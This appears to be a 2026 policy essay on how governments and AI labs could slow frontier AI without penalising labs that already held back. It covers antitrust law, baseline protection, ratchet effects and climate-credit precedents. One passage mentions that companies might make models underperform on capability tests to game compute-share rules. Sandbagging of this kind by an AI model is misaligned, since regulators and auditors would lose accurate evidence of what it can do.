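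None of the four layers limits what a company may train or sell, or how fast. The accord creates no regulatory requirements and states no penalty for signatories that ignore it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

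The accord does not raise *B_N*, the burden on a careless signatory in the incentive condition, except through the embarrassment of being caught. A company that doesn't take the audits seriously also saves the money that a more careful one spends on them. The outside audits could still become useful, because any later agreement to slow down would need someone who can tell whether each company is keeping it.

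### Conditional commitments

A lab that will not hold back alone can promise to hold back if its rivals do. Suppose Lab R commits to copying whatever Lab N does. Lab N can then no longer earn 75 by releasing while Lab R holds back. It earns 10 if both hold back and nothing if both release, so it holds back even without a fine, as long as it believes Lab R's promise and expects Lab R to notice what it does.

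The commitment needs a trigger, a fact that puts it into effect. In an early example, OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, observes that the charter defines neither what kind of project qualifies nor how close it must be. OpenAI could therefore deny that the trigger had ever occurred, and nobody could prove otherwise. Anthropic's promises that depend on its competitors have the same weakness, though it is milder.

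A precise trigger can still fail if every lab promises to hold back only after the others do, because then no lab goes first. A fixed date would solve this. For example, each lab could agree to hold back starting March 1 if four named rivals have signed by then.

Each lab also has to verify that the others are complying. Suppose the labs agree to hold back for 90 days, and Lab N cheats from the first day. If the 75 it can gain by cheating builds up evenly over that period, its gain passes the 10 it would get by complying after 12 days, so Lab R has to notice and respond before then to make cheating unprofitable. Lab R would notice a public release the same day, but a secret training run, or the internal use of a new model to develop its successor, could easily go unnoticed for 12 days. Amodei therefore calls evaluators who work inside the companies "the key step for *verifiability*". Anthropic's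 decision to admit them first doesn't slow anything down on its own, but it makes sense as preparation for a conditional agreement.

An exit clause states when a lab may stop complying with an agreement. Without one, a careful lab would have to keep waiting while a rival cheated, so few would sign. But if one company's breach releases all the others, a single unreliable member can end the agreement. Suppose five labs each have a 95% chance of keeping their word in any quarter, independently of each other. The chance that all five do so is 77% for the first quarter and only 36% for a full year.

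The agreement would be sturdier if the other labs responded to a minor breach by shortening their wait by a week instead of abandoning it, and if each lab promised 30 days' notice before leaving. The AI Futures Project suggests a similar approach for governments, in which the United States would tighten its limits if China adopted comparable ones and relax them if China sped up.

### The antitrust obstacle

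Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts treat nakedly anticompetitive conduct, such as fixing prices or dividing up markets, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

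Most safety cooperation appears to carry fairly low legal risk by these standards. Laboratories can test each other's models, share incident reports and alignment methods, or write common technical standards while still competing for customers. Felstead expects most such projects to survive a legal challenge, though that depends on each agreement's details. He suspects that fear of regulators still limits their scope. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used models already on the market, but testing unreleased ones would have been more useful for preventing harm.

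A joint pause is different because its purpose is to reduce output. Under the scheme Felstead considers, a lab whose model failed a safety threshold would notify its competitors, and all of them would stop developing that type of model until they had adequate safeguards. He thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily see it as an output restriction, which is a classic antitrust violation. The pause might be unlawful even under the rule of reason, because preventing a catastrophe is not obviously a benefit to competition.

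Antitrust law on agreements between competitors does not cover a company that decides on its own to pause. Conditional commitments are harder to classify. OpenAI, for example, promised that under certain conditions it would stop competing with another project and assist it. Felstead notes that a court might treat a promise only to stop competing as a unilateral act, but that assisting the other project presumably requires that project's consent. Two labs that each publicly promise to pause if the other does also come close to making and accepting an offer.

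The risk of an antitrust suit adds to *B_R*, the burden on labs that restrict. Suppose customers could show that a joint pause cost them $1 billion. Antitrust plaintiffs can normally recover three times their loss, so a 10% chance of losing the case would cost the labs an expected $300 million. A lab that refused to join the pause would not face this liability. Labs that wait because a statute requires it have not made an agreement with each other, which is another advantage of legislation like Amodei's.

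Felstead describes four routes to clearance short of a mandatory limit:

| Route | What it offers | Would it cover a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Business review by the Justice Department | Guidance on a specific plan before the labs carry it out | Possibly, if the department approves the plan |
| New guidelines from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission | A safe harbor for good-faith safety research | Only if the agencies write it in; they withdrew the old guidelines in December 2024 |
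| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason, and damages limited to the actual loss | No, because the act excludes agreements that restrict output |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats | No, because it covers only information |

He proposes that Congress amend the research act to allow output restrictions with a demonstrable link to reducing risk, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. In the example above, limiting damages to the actual loss would cut the expected cost from $300 million to $100 million. The main argument for such a change is that uncertainty alone deters careful companies. A lab's lawyers may advise against a pause that a court would eventually have allowed, and a ruling that takes years would come too late to address the danger from a model.

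Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and offer their own structure for safety talks in the meantime. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that may lawfully agree to delay models for safety could also do so to prolong sales of their existing ones, and an outsider would have trouble telling the difference. The few firms at the frontier could also set a safety threshold that they already met and a new entrant did not.

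A narrow antitrust exemption would address part of this worry. It could cover only pauses that are tied to a named dangerous capability, have an expiry date and can be ended by a designated official, and it could exclude any discussion of prices or customers. A broad exemption for "safety cooperation" would be much harder to defend. Labs that say antitrust law prevents them from pausing could submit one specific plan for business review. The review would be slow, but a refusal would be better evidence for an exemption than a general fear of prosecution.

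In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the laboratories set the pace at all. He believes Amodei means what he writes, but argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic and that the company will revise it whenever it becomes inconvenient. He also thinks voluntary monitoring fails because evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill will end up either outmatched or seeking a job there. Supervisors can work inside banks, by contrast, because the government requires it and can impose severe fines.

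Karpf's second point is strong against agreements such as the White House accord, and the arithmetic above supports it, since a limit with no penalty leaves cheating profitable. It is much weaker against a statute, which Amodei went on to propose in November. The charge of self-interest is harder to assess. Removing the penalty on caution means requiring every lab to take the same precautions, and a lab that already takes them will always gain when its rivals must do so too. A better test is whether the rule also burdens the company that proposes it. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would burden Anthropic more than its present 14-day wait, but a requirement to admit evaluators it has already admitted would burden it very little.

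### Developers outside the limit

A US law covers only some of the companies that matter. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If a 60-day wait delayed American labs by four months and Chinese developers did not slow down, the American labs would lose between a third and two thirds of that lead. *p* would then return for the American labs as a group, with Chinese developers in the position of Lab N.

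If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too. The AI Futures Project points out that Chinese developers learn partly by training on the outputs of American models and by stealing American methods, so they would have less to copy. Amodei would also tighten export controls on chips. He writes as though a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small, but Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows without an agreement with China. The two governments have so far taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is much less than a common limit.

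Even inside the United States, a waiting period would be harder for open-weight developers to comply with than for closed labs. A closed lab can sell access to a new model while keeping its own researchers from using it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot stop anyone from using them for research the same day. To comply, it would probably have to postpone the release and lose the revenue *d* that a closed lab keeps.

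A fixed delay also hurts smaller firms more. A startup with $50 million in cash that spends $10 million a month would use 60% of its cash in a 90-day wait if it earned nothing meanwhile, whereas a company with billions in quarterly revenue from older models would barely be affected. Restricting the law to companies near the frontier spares most startups, but not a smaller lab that is just catching up. Its new model improves on its old one much more than the leader's does, so each day of waiting slows its research more.

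Lawmakers could exempt a developer's model if it is no more capable than those its competitors already use for research. Followers could then catch up without waiting, but the leader would again be the only one holding back.

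## How later limits can punish earlier restraint

A legislature that wants to set binding limits for every developer has to decide how much each one may do. Figures for each developer's activity last year are easy to obtain, and regulators in other fields have often used past activity as a starting point. Under such a rule, a lab that held back last year starts with a low limit.

### Grandfathering

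Grandfathering means handing out allowances in proportion to past activity. In its simplest form,

*allowance = λ × activity in the base year,*

where *λ* is the fraction of past activity that the regulator permits. A company that cut its base-year activity by *Δ* forfeits *λΔ* of allowance for as long as the rule lasts.

Suppose Lab R and Lab N each use 100 units of training compute, and Lab R voluntarily cuts to 60. A regulator then holds each lab to 80% of last year's use. Lab R gets 48 units and Lab N gets 80, so the lab that did nothing may now train with two thirds more compute than the lab that held back. Other rules would divide the compute differently:

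| Rule | Lab R | Lab N | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of last year's use | 48 | 80 | 128 |
| 64% of use in the year before Lab R's cut | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| 80% of use in the year before Lab R's cut | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Equal cap | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| Auction of 128 units | what it buys | what it buys | 128 |

With the total fixed at 128, moving the base year to protect Lab R takes 16 units from Lab N. The regulator could avoid this loss by letting the total rise to 160, but the public would then get a weaker limit. The equal cap gives the same result as the earlier base year only because the two labs started at the same size. If Lab N had started at 200 units, an equal cap would cut it far more deeply than Lab R, however careful either had been.

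Past use does not matter in an auction. If Lab R still wants only 60 units, it pays for 60 and Lab N can buy the other 68. If Lab R wants to return to 100, it bids on the same terms as Lab N. Rolfe (1999), in *Early Crediting and Baseline Protection*, a brief for a Canadian environmental law group, points out that a company that cut emissions early pays less under an auction or a tax. The drawback for AI is that the richest lab can buy the most compute, and Lab N may be richer because it did not hold back.

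Grandfathering can discourage caution before any law exists. If Lab R thinks the 80% rule has a one in four chance of being adopted, it should expect a cut of 40 units to reduce its later allowance by 8 units on average. In *Closing the Gap*, Rolfe, Michaelowa and Dutschke (1999) described this problem in climate policy, where companies that feared grandfathering had a reason to delay emission cuts.

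Rolfe doubts that early action always leaves a company worse off. A factory that saved energy may have gained more from lower fuel bills than it later loses in permits, and a rival that did nothing may have had no cheap cuts to make. Neither point applies much to Lab R. An efficient factory permanently needs fewer permits, but a lab that trained less while it worked on safety will probably want its compute back. And Lab N could have made the same cut at any time by training less.

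### Choosing a base date

If companies know the base year in advance, they can inflate their activity during it. At *λ* = 0.8, an allowance that lasts five years gives a lab 4 units of later compute for every extra unit it uses in the base year, so it might run training jobs it has no use for. Averaging over three years reduces this return to about 1.3 units, but a lab that knows all three years in advance can inflate its use in each of them.

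China's limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that strongly warm the climate, show how later limits can punish earlier restraint. A 2016 agreement made 2020 to 2022 the benchmark period for limits starting in 2024. According to CCR's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020), some Chinese producers sped up construction of HFC plants to have them ready before the benchmark period and compete for larger quotas. CGTN's *China clips hydrofluorocarbon production to reduce global warming* (2022) reports that China's environment ministry barred companies from building or expanding HFC plants from January 1, 2022, when two of the three benchmark years were already over.

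The US Environmental Protection Agency based each company's 2022 HFC allowances on its three highest non-consecutive years of production or import between 2011 and 2019, a period that had already ended. Using the highest years protected some early restraint, because a company could cut back for several years without lowering its figure. But a company had to have produced or imported HFCs in 2020 to qualify, so one that had stopped by then got nothing under this formula.

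For a limit on AI compute, the base period should end before companies had good reason to expect the limit. The employees' letter of July 28, 2026 is a reasonable marker, though some labs may have expected limits sooner. An early date would leave newer labs with no history in the base period, so they would need a separate reserve. Basing each lab's share on its highest years would help less than it did with HFCs. Frontier labs' use of compute has grown so quickly that their highest years are usually their latest, so a lab that held back recently would still be at a disadvantage.

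### Baseline protection

When the regulator has to use a recent base year, it can correct the figures of companies that held back. Baseline protection is a guarantee that reductions made before a rule will not shrink a company's later allowance. Rolfe recommends providing it through "reconstructed" baselines, which add back the emissions that a company avoided. This method would raise Lab R's figure from 60 back to 100. If both labs had been growing and Lab N had reached 200 while Lab R stayed at 100, Lab R's reconstructed figure would be about 200.

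A government can promise this at little immediate cost, because the promise takes effect only if it later chooses grandfathering. Rolfe attaches several conditions:

- The company must show a real, measurable reduction that others can verify.
- Regulators should subtract any activity that merely moved elsewhere. If Lab R cut its own training by 40 units but paid a partner to do 30 units of it, its baseline should rise by only 10.
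- A company should not get both baseline protection and credits for the same early reduction.
- The company does not have to prove additionality, meaning that it would not have made the reduction anyway. A company considering a barely profitable cut might otherwise put it off for fear of failing the test and losing allowance.

Verification is the hard part for AI because a lab can easily exaggerate what it would have trained. If Lab R persuaded the regulator that it would have used 150 units instead of 100, it would get about 77 of the 128 available units and Lab N would get 51. A regulator should therefore rely on records from before the cut, such as chip reservations and approved training schedules, and reject plans that a lab wrote afterwards.

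Rolfe would protect only reductions made after the government announces its guarantee, since an incentive cannot influence reductions already made. Others also have to pay for the protection. Rolfe estimated that extending it back to 1990 could take up to 3% of Canada's emissions budget under the Kyoto Protocol and cost other firms one to three billion dollars. Any cut-off date also leaves out companies that acted just before it.

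The case for protecting past restraint is stronger than Rolfe allows. A lab deciding whether to hold back next year will notice how the government treated labs that held back in 2026, and may not believe a promise that excludes those labs. But protecting every past restriction would invite old and unverifiable claims. A sensible compromise would cover earlier restrictions that a lab announced publicly at the time and can document.

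### The ratchet effect

Baseline protection adds units back to a lab's baseline, but it doesn't stop a regulator from learning from the lab's performance that a stricter standard is feasible. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analyzed this problem in economic planning, where planners set future targets based partly on current performance. A factory manager must weigh a bonus for good results now against harder targets later. Suppose a factory earns a bonus of 1 for each unit above target, and each year's target rises by a tenth of the previous year's excess. If the manager discounts future income at 10% a year, the harder targets cancel half the value of the bonus.

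Weitzman assumed that the planner commits in advance to a method of revising targets. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983 working paper; final version 1985), Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole considered the more realistic case of a planner who makes no such commitment. Their planner does not know whether a firm is highly productive. The planner sets a reward for the first period, observes output, and then sets a new reward. A productive firm earns more when the planner thinks it is probably unproductive, so it has a reason to produce less at first. The planner may therefore have to pay a larger bonus per unit in the first period than it otherwise would, to persuade the firm to reveal what it can do.

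In regulation, the hidden information is how cheaply a company can take a precaution. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) models a government that sets a demanding standard for cars before the technology to meet it exists, but cannot commit to keeping that standard. As summarized in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006), an industry that decides jointly how much to invest has a reason to invest too little when the regulator does not know what the industry could achieve. If the industry has nothing ready by the deadline, enforcement becomes very expensive for society, a point also made in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988), so the regulator may retreat. California adopted a zero-emission vehicle requirement in 1990 and postponed it several times because few suitable vehicles were commercially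 viable.

An AI lab faces the same problem when it reports that a safeguard works. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers. That estimate is useful to a regulator, who might reasonably conclude that every lab can afford such monitoring. But the regulator might also conclude that OpenAI could afford twice as much. A lab that expects the second response has a reason to exaggerate its costs or leave a promising safeguard undeveloped.

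Real companies rarely reveal what they could have done, so the clearest tests of the ratchet effect come from experiments. In *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, Cardella and Depew (2016) paid people to stuff fundraising letters into envelopes in two ten-minute periods. Workers in the control group earned 20 cents per envelope throughout and finished an average of 34.6 in the first period. In another group, anyone who finished more than 29 in the first period had their pay cut to 10 cents per envelope in the second. This group averaged 29.4 in the first period, about 15% fewer, and 71% of its members finished 29 or fewer, versus 24% of the control group. Holding back also made workers less productive later, probably because they had practiced less.

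The effect nearly disappeared when Cardella and Depew judged workers as a group. Pay fell for all seven people in a session if at least four of them produced more than 29. Each worker could exceed 29 and hope that enough others would hold back, and average output was 33.5, not statistically different from the control group's. When the seven could talk for three minutes beforehand, average output fell to 31.7 and 53% of workers stopped at 29 or fewer.

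Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. Cardella and Depew describe a field experiment in which tree planters worked more slowly during a trial period when low output could earn them a higher rate afterwards. *Gaming against Managers in Incentive Systems* (Cooper, 1999) reports that, in tests with Chinese students and managers, productive players learned to imitate unproductive ones only gradually and incompletely. In one earlier laboratory test, most players did not hide their ability, but those acting as managers seldom punished high output with harder quotas. The ratchet effect seems to depend on people expecting a harder target, and an envelope worker who knows the exact threshold can respond much more easily than a lab guessing at future regulation.

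The group result suggests that a regulator should base its standards on what several labs can do, so that no lab determines its own target. This works less well if the labs coordinate. The White House accord commits its signatories to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on how little to reveal. In a similar case, the European Commission found in 2021 that the carmakers BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had colluded to restrict the effectiveness of their diesel emission controls.

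Competition can also weaken the ratchet effect. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found that the effect nearly disappeared from their experiment when they introduced labor market competition. This remedy is hard to apply to regulation. An employer that exploits good workers may lose them to another employer, but a lab cannot easily switch national regulators.

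### When a company wants its practice to become the rule

Competition between the regulated companies can have the opposite effect. A company that finds a cheap precaution may want the regulator to require it, because its rivals will have to spend more to comply. In a simple market with two firms that Puller uses as an example, a firm's profit is proportional to

*(a − 2k₁ + k₂)²,*

where *a* measures demand, *k₁* is the firm's own cost per unit and *k₂* is its rival's. A stricter standard therefore raises the firm's profit only if it raises the rival's cost by more than twice as much as its own. If monitoring would add 2 to Lab R's cost and 5 to Lab N's, Lab R gains from a rule requiring it. If it would add only 3 to Lab N's, Lab R loses.

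Puller compared a regulator that commits to its standard in advance with one that adjusts the standard after seeing what firms have invented. A monopolist facing the adjustable standard invents nothing, and society gets 83% of the possible benefit from regulation, compared with 98% when the regulator commits in advance. With two competing firms, the figures are 99% and 100%, because a firm that suppresses its own invention risks letting its rival invent something and raise the firm's costs. These figures come from one set of assumed numbers, and Puller warns that the results are sensitive to them.

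The advantage also shrinks if rivals can copy the invention. In Puller's example, two firms facing an adjustable standard stop inventing once 80% of each firm's technology leaks to the other. This is a problem for AI safety because the public benefits when a lab shares a good safeguard, but sharing it removes the lab's reason to welcome a rule requiring it.

Puller's historical cases show how mixed companies' motives can be. DuPont spent more than $400 million on substitutes for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, then supported international limits on those chemicals. The head of the UN Environment Programme said of the negotiations that "it was all who was going to gain an edge over who". The oil company Unocal showed California regulators in 1991 that it could make cleaner gasoline fairly cheaply, but did not mention its pending patents. The state's new standard overlapped with those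 patents, and courts later let Unocal collect 5.75 cents per gallon from refiners that infringed them. DuPont's case is the better precedent for safety rules, since its advantage came from being ready for a limit that the world needed anyway. A regulator can guard against hidden patent claims like Unocal's by requiring companies to disclose patents on any safeguard they recommend.

Lab R gains if a regulator adopts its present practice as the rule, but it may lose if the regulator takes that practice as evidence that every lab can do much more. A regulator could reduce this risk by promising that for a fixed period, perhaps a year, it will not require more than labs have already demonstrated. A longer promise would give labs more confidence but would be dangerous because AI changes so quickly.

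### Four designs for slowing AI development

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to slow frontier AI. It compared them mainly by how much they would reduce risk and how easily officials could enforce them, and did not discuss labs that had already restricted themselves. The effects on those labs described here therefore come from analyzing the proposed rules, and the examples are invented.

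Under a temporary pause, no company could improve its frontier models, including those it uses internally. One way to enforce this would be to require companies to use their computing power only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. A pause needs no base year, but it fixes the labs' positions on the day it starts. If Lab R were three months behind because it had postponed a training run, it would stay that far behind and have to compete for customers with an older model throughout the pause, though it would at least not fall further behind. The AI Futures Project also warns that companies might generate training data in advance and save it for later, which would leave Lab R worse off if it had chosen not to.

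Under a rule setting minimum shares of compute, each company would devote perhaps 70% of its compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results it publishes, with some exceptions. That leaves 5% for making models more capable. The shares apply to the compute a company has now, so a lab that bought fewer chips last year can buy more and catch up. A lab that already devotes 25% to published safety research would meet that minimum without changes, while a rival at 5% would have to shift another 20% of its compute to such research.

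But the 70% share could hurt a lab that withholds a model. Suppose Lab R has 100 units of compute, but customers want only enough of its older models to use 50 units. To keep outside use at 70% of the total, it can run only about 71 units and must leave 29 idle. Its safety research falls to 18 units, while Lab N, which has plenty of customers, does 25. Letting labs replace outside sales with additional safety research would fix this.

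This design could also create a ratchet effect. The government would measure capabilities and adjust the shares, so companies might make their models underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. It also recommends starting the safety share at about 5% and raising it once the arrangement works, so a lab that makes an early trial succeed would bring about a higher requirement sooner. That requirement would apply to every lab, so the trial would do little to change Lab R's position relative to Lab N.

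One possible limit would let companies use a model to help develop AI only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A lab that had kept a new model out of its own research would do fairly well under this rule. Suppose Lab N and Lab R both finished a model on July 1, Lab N used its model for research immediately, Lab R did not, and the rule takes effect on January 1. Both labs may use their models for research from April 1, so Lab N has to stop for three months and Lab R gets full credit for the time it already waited, which Amodei's waiting period would not guarantee. Lab N still keeps whatever it learned in the first six months.

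The rule is less favorable to a lab that delayed training. If Lab R finished its model six weeks later than it could have, the rule also lets it start using the model for research six weeks later, so the delay remains but does not grow. The AI Futures Project also mentions a limit based on capability instead of age, which would let Lab R catch up by allowing every lab to use models up to the same capability level.

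Under a **ceiling on risk**, outside assessors would estimate the chance that each company's operations will cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would require each company to keep that chance below a limit. The AI Futures Project's illustrative limit is an average of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. If assessors put Lab R at 0.4% and Lab N at 1.6%, Lab N has to become safer or slow down, while Lab R can continue and take on somewhat more risk. In principle, this limit treats Lab R best, because precautions that still reduce risk count no matter when the lab adopted them. However, a release that Lab R delayed last year counts only if the delay makes the coming month safer.

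Lab R would lose its margin below the ceiling if officials took its 0.4% as proof that everyone could meet a lower one. Careful testing could also hurt Lab R. If it looks harder for dangerous behavior, it will probably find more, and assessors who rely on each company's own tests might rate it as riskier than Lab N. The AI Futures Project would give assessors the same access as employees at every company, so they could look for dangers that Lab N had not tested for.

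## Credit for acting before the rules exist: the climate policy record

Baseline protection stops a later limit from penalizing a company that held back, but it does not reward the company for doing so. Credit for early action rewards a company that cuts back before a rule exists by giving it credit it can use once the rule applies. Congress considered the idea in the late 1990s, when American companies expected limits on greenhouse gases and did not know how cuts they had already made would count under those limits.

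In the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, the United States agreed to bring its emissions 7% below their 1990 level in the years 2008 to 2012. That left a decade in which cuts were optional. The Pew Center on Global Climate Change's *Analysis of early action crediting proposals* (1998) found many companies concerned that they would not get credit under a later program for cuts they made before it began. The treaty made this worse by giving credit for early projects in developing countries but not for the same projects at home. The Pew Center also expected US emissions to reach about 30% above the 1990 level by 2008, so if the country waited until then, it would have to cut emissions by roughly a quarter at once.

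Cutting emissions early can hurt a company. It may shrink the company's later emissions allowance. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* (DiMascio 2007) also points out that a company that has already made its cheapest cuts has to pay more for the next ones.

### How S. 547 would have worked

The main proposal was the U.S. Senate's *Credit for Voluntary Reductions Act* (1999), or S. 547, which six Republicans and six Democrats introduced that March. It would have allowed the President to sign binding contracts, called early action agreements, with individual companies. A company would have received one credit for each metric ton of greenhouse gas it cut, and each credit would have let it emit one ton under a later federal climate law.

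For cuts from 1999 onward, the basic formula was

*credits = sum over the years of (baseline − actual emissions),*

where the baseline was the company's average annual emissions from 1996 to 1998. A company with a baseline of 100 tons that emitted 100, 90, 85 and 80 tons over four years would earn 0 + 10 + 15 + 20 = 45 credits.

Several provisions aimed to keep companies from earning credits on paper alone:

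- An agreement had to cover nearly all the sources a company owned in the United States, so it could not count a clean plant and leave out a dirty one.
- A new plant could raise the baseline only by what the most efficient technology on the market would have emitted.
- Cuts earned nothing if the emissions had simply moved to a source outside the agreement.
- Companies had to report every year, in public, and open their records to inspectors.

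The bill was much more generous toward past cuts. A company could claim one credit for each ton it had cut between 1991 and 1998, if it had reported the cut to the government at the time and could verify it. Regulators could instead let it choose a base period as early as 1990. A company that made a lasting cut of one ton a year in 1991 could then collect 17 credits by the end of 2007, while one that made the same cut in 2007 would get only one. The larger reward would go to the 1991 cut, which no incentive could influence because it had already been made.

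A company could save its credits or sell them, and it would keep them in addition to any allowance it received under the later law. The bill also protected the company's baseline. Suppose a company with a baseline of 100 tons cut its emissions to 80 tons in 2005, and Congress later gave every company an allowance of 90% of its 2005 emissions. The bill would add the 20 tons back to the company's 2005 emissions, raising its allowance from 72 tons to 90, and the company would also keep 20 credits for that year. Rolfe's conditions would have ruled out giving both benefits for the same cut.

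The credits would have value only if Congress later limited emissions, and the bill did not commit it to do so. Lab R, in the earlier example, lost 70 by holding back alone. If it thought a law had a 30% chance of passing, a credit would need a face value of about 233 to make up that loss on average.

### Why the bill failed

The Senate had not ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and opponents saw the credits as a way around the Senate. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, made this case about a similar October 1998 bill in *Credit for Early Implementation*. It argued that companies could not cash in their credits unless the United States adopted Kyoto or something like it, so every company with credits would have a financial reason to support ratification.

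The same argument dominated the opening of a House hearing on July 15, 1999, recorded in the Committee on Government Reform's *Credit for Early Action* (2000). The subcommittee's chairman, David McIntosh, said credits would set private interests against the public good, and Paul Ryan asked whether they would bypass the Senate's power over treaties. The subcommittee's staff director, Marlo Lewis, had argued against the credits for the Competitive Enterprise Institute earlier that year.

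Both environmentalists and industry supported the bill. The Environmental Defense Fund welcomed it in *EDF Applauds Bipartisan Breakthrough in Climate Policy* (1999), and the International Climate Change Partnership, a group of large manufacturers, called it "a credible start" and urged every senator to co-sponsor it. But some people who wanted strict climate policy disliked the design. *Early crediting of emissions reduction* concluded that credits for early reductions make sense only with conservative baselines, incentives for innovation and room for institutions to learn, and that the American bill did not meet these criteria. The bill's lead sponsor, John Chafee, died in autumn 1999.

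Congress never passed S. 547. What its opponents said at the hearing does not establish which argument hurt the bill most, but its tie to an unpopular treaty probably did more damage than any flaw in its accounting. In 2007, DiMascio found that companies still had no legal basis for claiming credit for early cuts. Because the program never ran, nobody knows how many companies would have cut emissions to earn its credits.

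For AI, the lobbying effect could be useful, because credits would give a restrained lab a reason to push for a common limit that its rivals oppose. People who think the limit is a bad idea would object for the same reason McIntosh did. Even supporters of a limit should expect labs with credits to lobby for whichever version makes those credits most valuable.

### Who pays for the credits

Kyoto would have given the United States a fixed emissions budget, and domestic cuts before 2008 could not enlarge it. Any credit for early cuts therefore had to come out of other companies' allowances. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Early Action Crediting* illustrates this with four companies that emit 25 tons each and a national budget of 80 tons. Without credits, each company gets 20 allowances. If the government sets aside 20 allowances for early cuts and companies A and B earn them all, they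 end up with 25 each, while C and D get 15 each.

The example assumes that early cuts would not otherwise affect a company's share. Suppose instead that A and B each cut to 20 tons, and the government then hands out the 80 allowances in proportion to emissions. C and D now gain at the expense of A and B:

| | A and B (cut early), each | C and D (waited), each |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no credits | 20 | 20 |
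| Shares in proportion to emissions after the cuts | 17.8 | 22.2 |
| 20 allowances set aside for early cuts | 25 | 15 |
| 4 allowances set aside for early cuts | 21 | 19 |

The fixed pool is an argument against generous credits, but it doesn't justify ignoring early cuts, since that can shift allowances away from those who made them. Equal shares are neutral in this example. Giving A and B more than an equal share compensates them with allowances taken from C and D.

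Supporters of early credits accepted this. The Center for Clean Air Policy, which had drafted its own crediting proposal, said the program would reward early reducers at the expense of those who did not take part, as quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute. The Center and the power company Niagara Mohawk proposed limiting credits to 5% of the national budget (the last row of the table). The limit protects C and D fairly well but makes each credit less certain, because A and B do not know how many others will claim a share.

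The think tank also expected most of the companies left out to be small ones without the money or expertise to run a reduction project. Some larger companies would join only to avoid losing allowances to other participants.

### When early credits save money

Spreading a large emissions cut over several years usually costs less than making it all at once. Suppose that cutting *x* units in one period costs *x*²/2, and that a country must cut 10 units in the second of two periods. Making the whole cut in that period costs 50. If the treaty lets the country bank early cuts, or count them toward the later target, it can cut 5 units in each period for a total cost of 25.

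Without banking, the country still has to cut 10 units in the second period, and the last of them costs 10. A credit that spares a company one of those cuts is therefore worth 10 to the company, so companies keep making early cuts until the last one costs 10. They cut 10 units early at a cost of 50, and the country still spends 50 later. If each unit cut early brings 3 in climate benefits, the early cuts bring 30 in benefits at a cost of 50. Cutting only 3 units early would have been better.

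Parry and Toman calculated in *Early Emissions Reduction Programs* (2000) that credits for early carbon dioxide cuts could easily save the United States several billion dollars a year if the country as a whole could bank those cuts. If only individual companies could bank them, the credits could easily cause too many early cuts and a net economic loss. Kyoto did not allow national banking of domestic cuts, and the journal version, *Early Emission Reduction Programs* (2002), concluded that the benefits of early credits would probably be limited without it. An early cap with tradable permits could avoid many of these problems, as long as the cap is not too strict, because the government would choose the amount of early cuts directly.

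Kennedy (2002), in *Optimal early action on greenhouse gas emissions*, argues against rewarding early cuts at all, because a country saves money through well-planned early investment, which may or may not reduce emissions early. A power company might do best to spend five years developing a much cleaner plant, which would cut no emissions until it opened. A credit for immediate cuts would push the company to patch up its old plant instead. In simulations based on the Canadian economy, the losses from such distortions could reach many billions of dollars.

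Both results matter for AI. A lab that could earn credits only by delaying releases might move staff away from security work that would take two years to produce results. The banking problem is more serious. A ton of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage whether it is emitted in 2000 or 2008, so exchanging an early ton for a later one is reasonable. Delays in releasing AI models can't be exchanged this way, because some models are much more dangerous than others. Suppose Lab R withholds a model for 90 days in 2026 and uses the credit in 2028 to skip a 90-day safety wait on a far more capable model. The public would then face a larger danger in 2028 in return for having avoided a smaller one in 2026.

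A credit for AI restraint should therefore never exempt a lab from a safety requirement. It could instead earn the lab lower regulatory fees, time on government computers, or an earlier place in the queue for official testing. If the industry's total compute were limited, the credit could also earn the lab a larger share, though other labs would then get less.

### Paying for what would have happened anyway

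Companies had been reporting emission cuts to a voluntary Energy Department registry since the mid-1990s, and S. 547 would have let them turn verified reports into credits. GAO's *Climate Change* (1998), a review by Congress's audit agency, covers the registry's first two years, when 250 organizations claimed about 257 million tons of reductions. Only 22 (9%) reported a reduction in the whole organization's emissions relative to its past emissions. If claims had only needed to cover the whole organization, 91 (36%) would have qualified. No one had independently verified any of the reductions.

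These figures do not show that the other claims were false. The Energy Department had designed the registry to attract participants, so it let them choose their own baselines and certify their own figures. Most participants measured their cuts against a projection of what they would otherwise have emitted. If a government later based payments on such a registry, it would be paying for claims it had never meant to verify.

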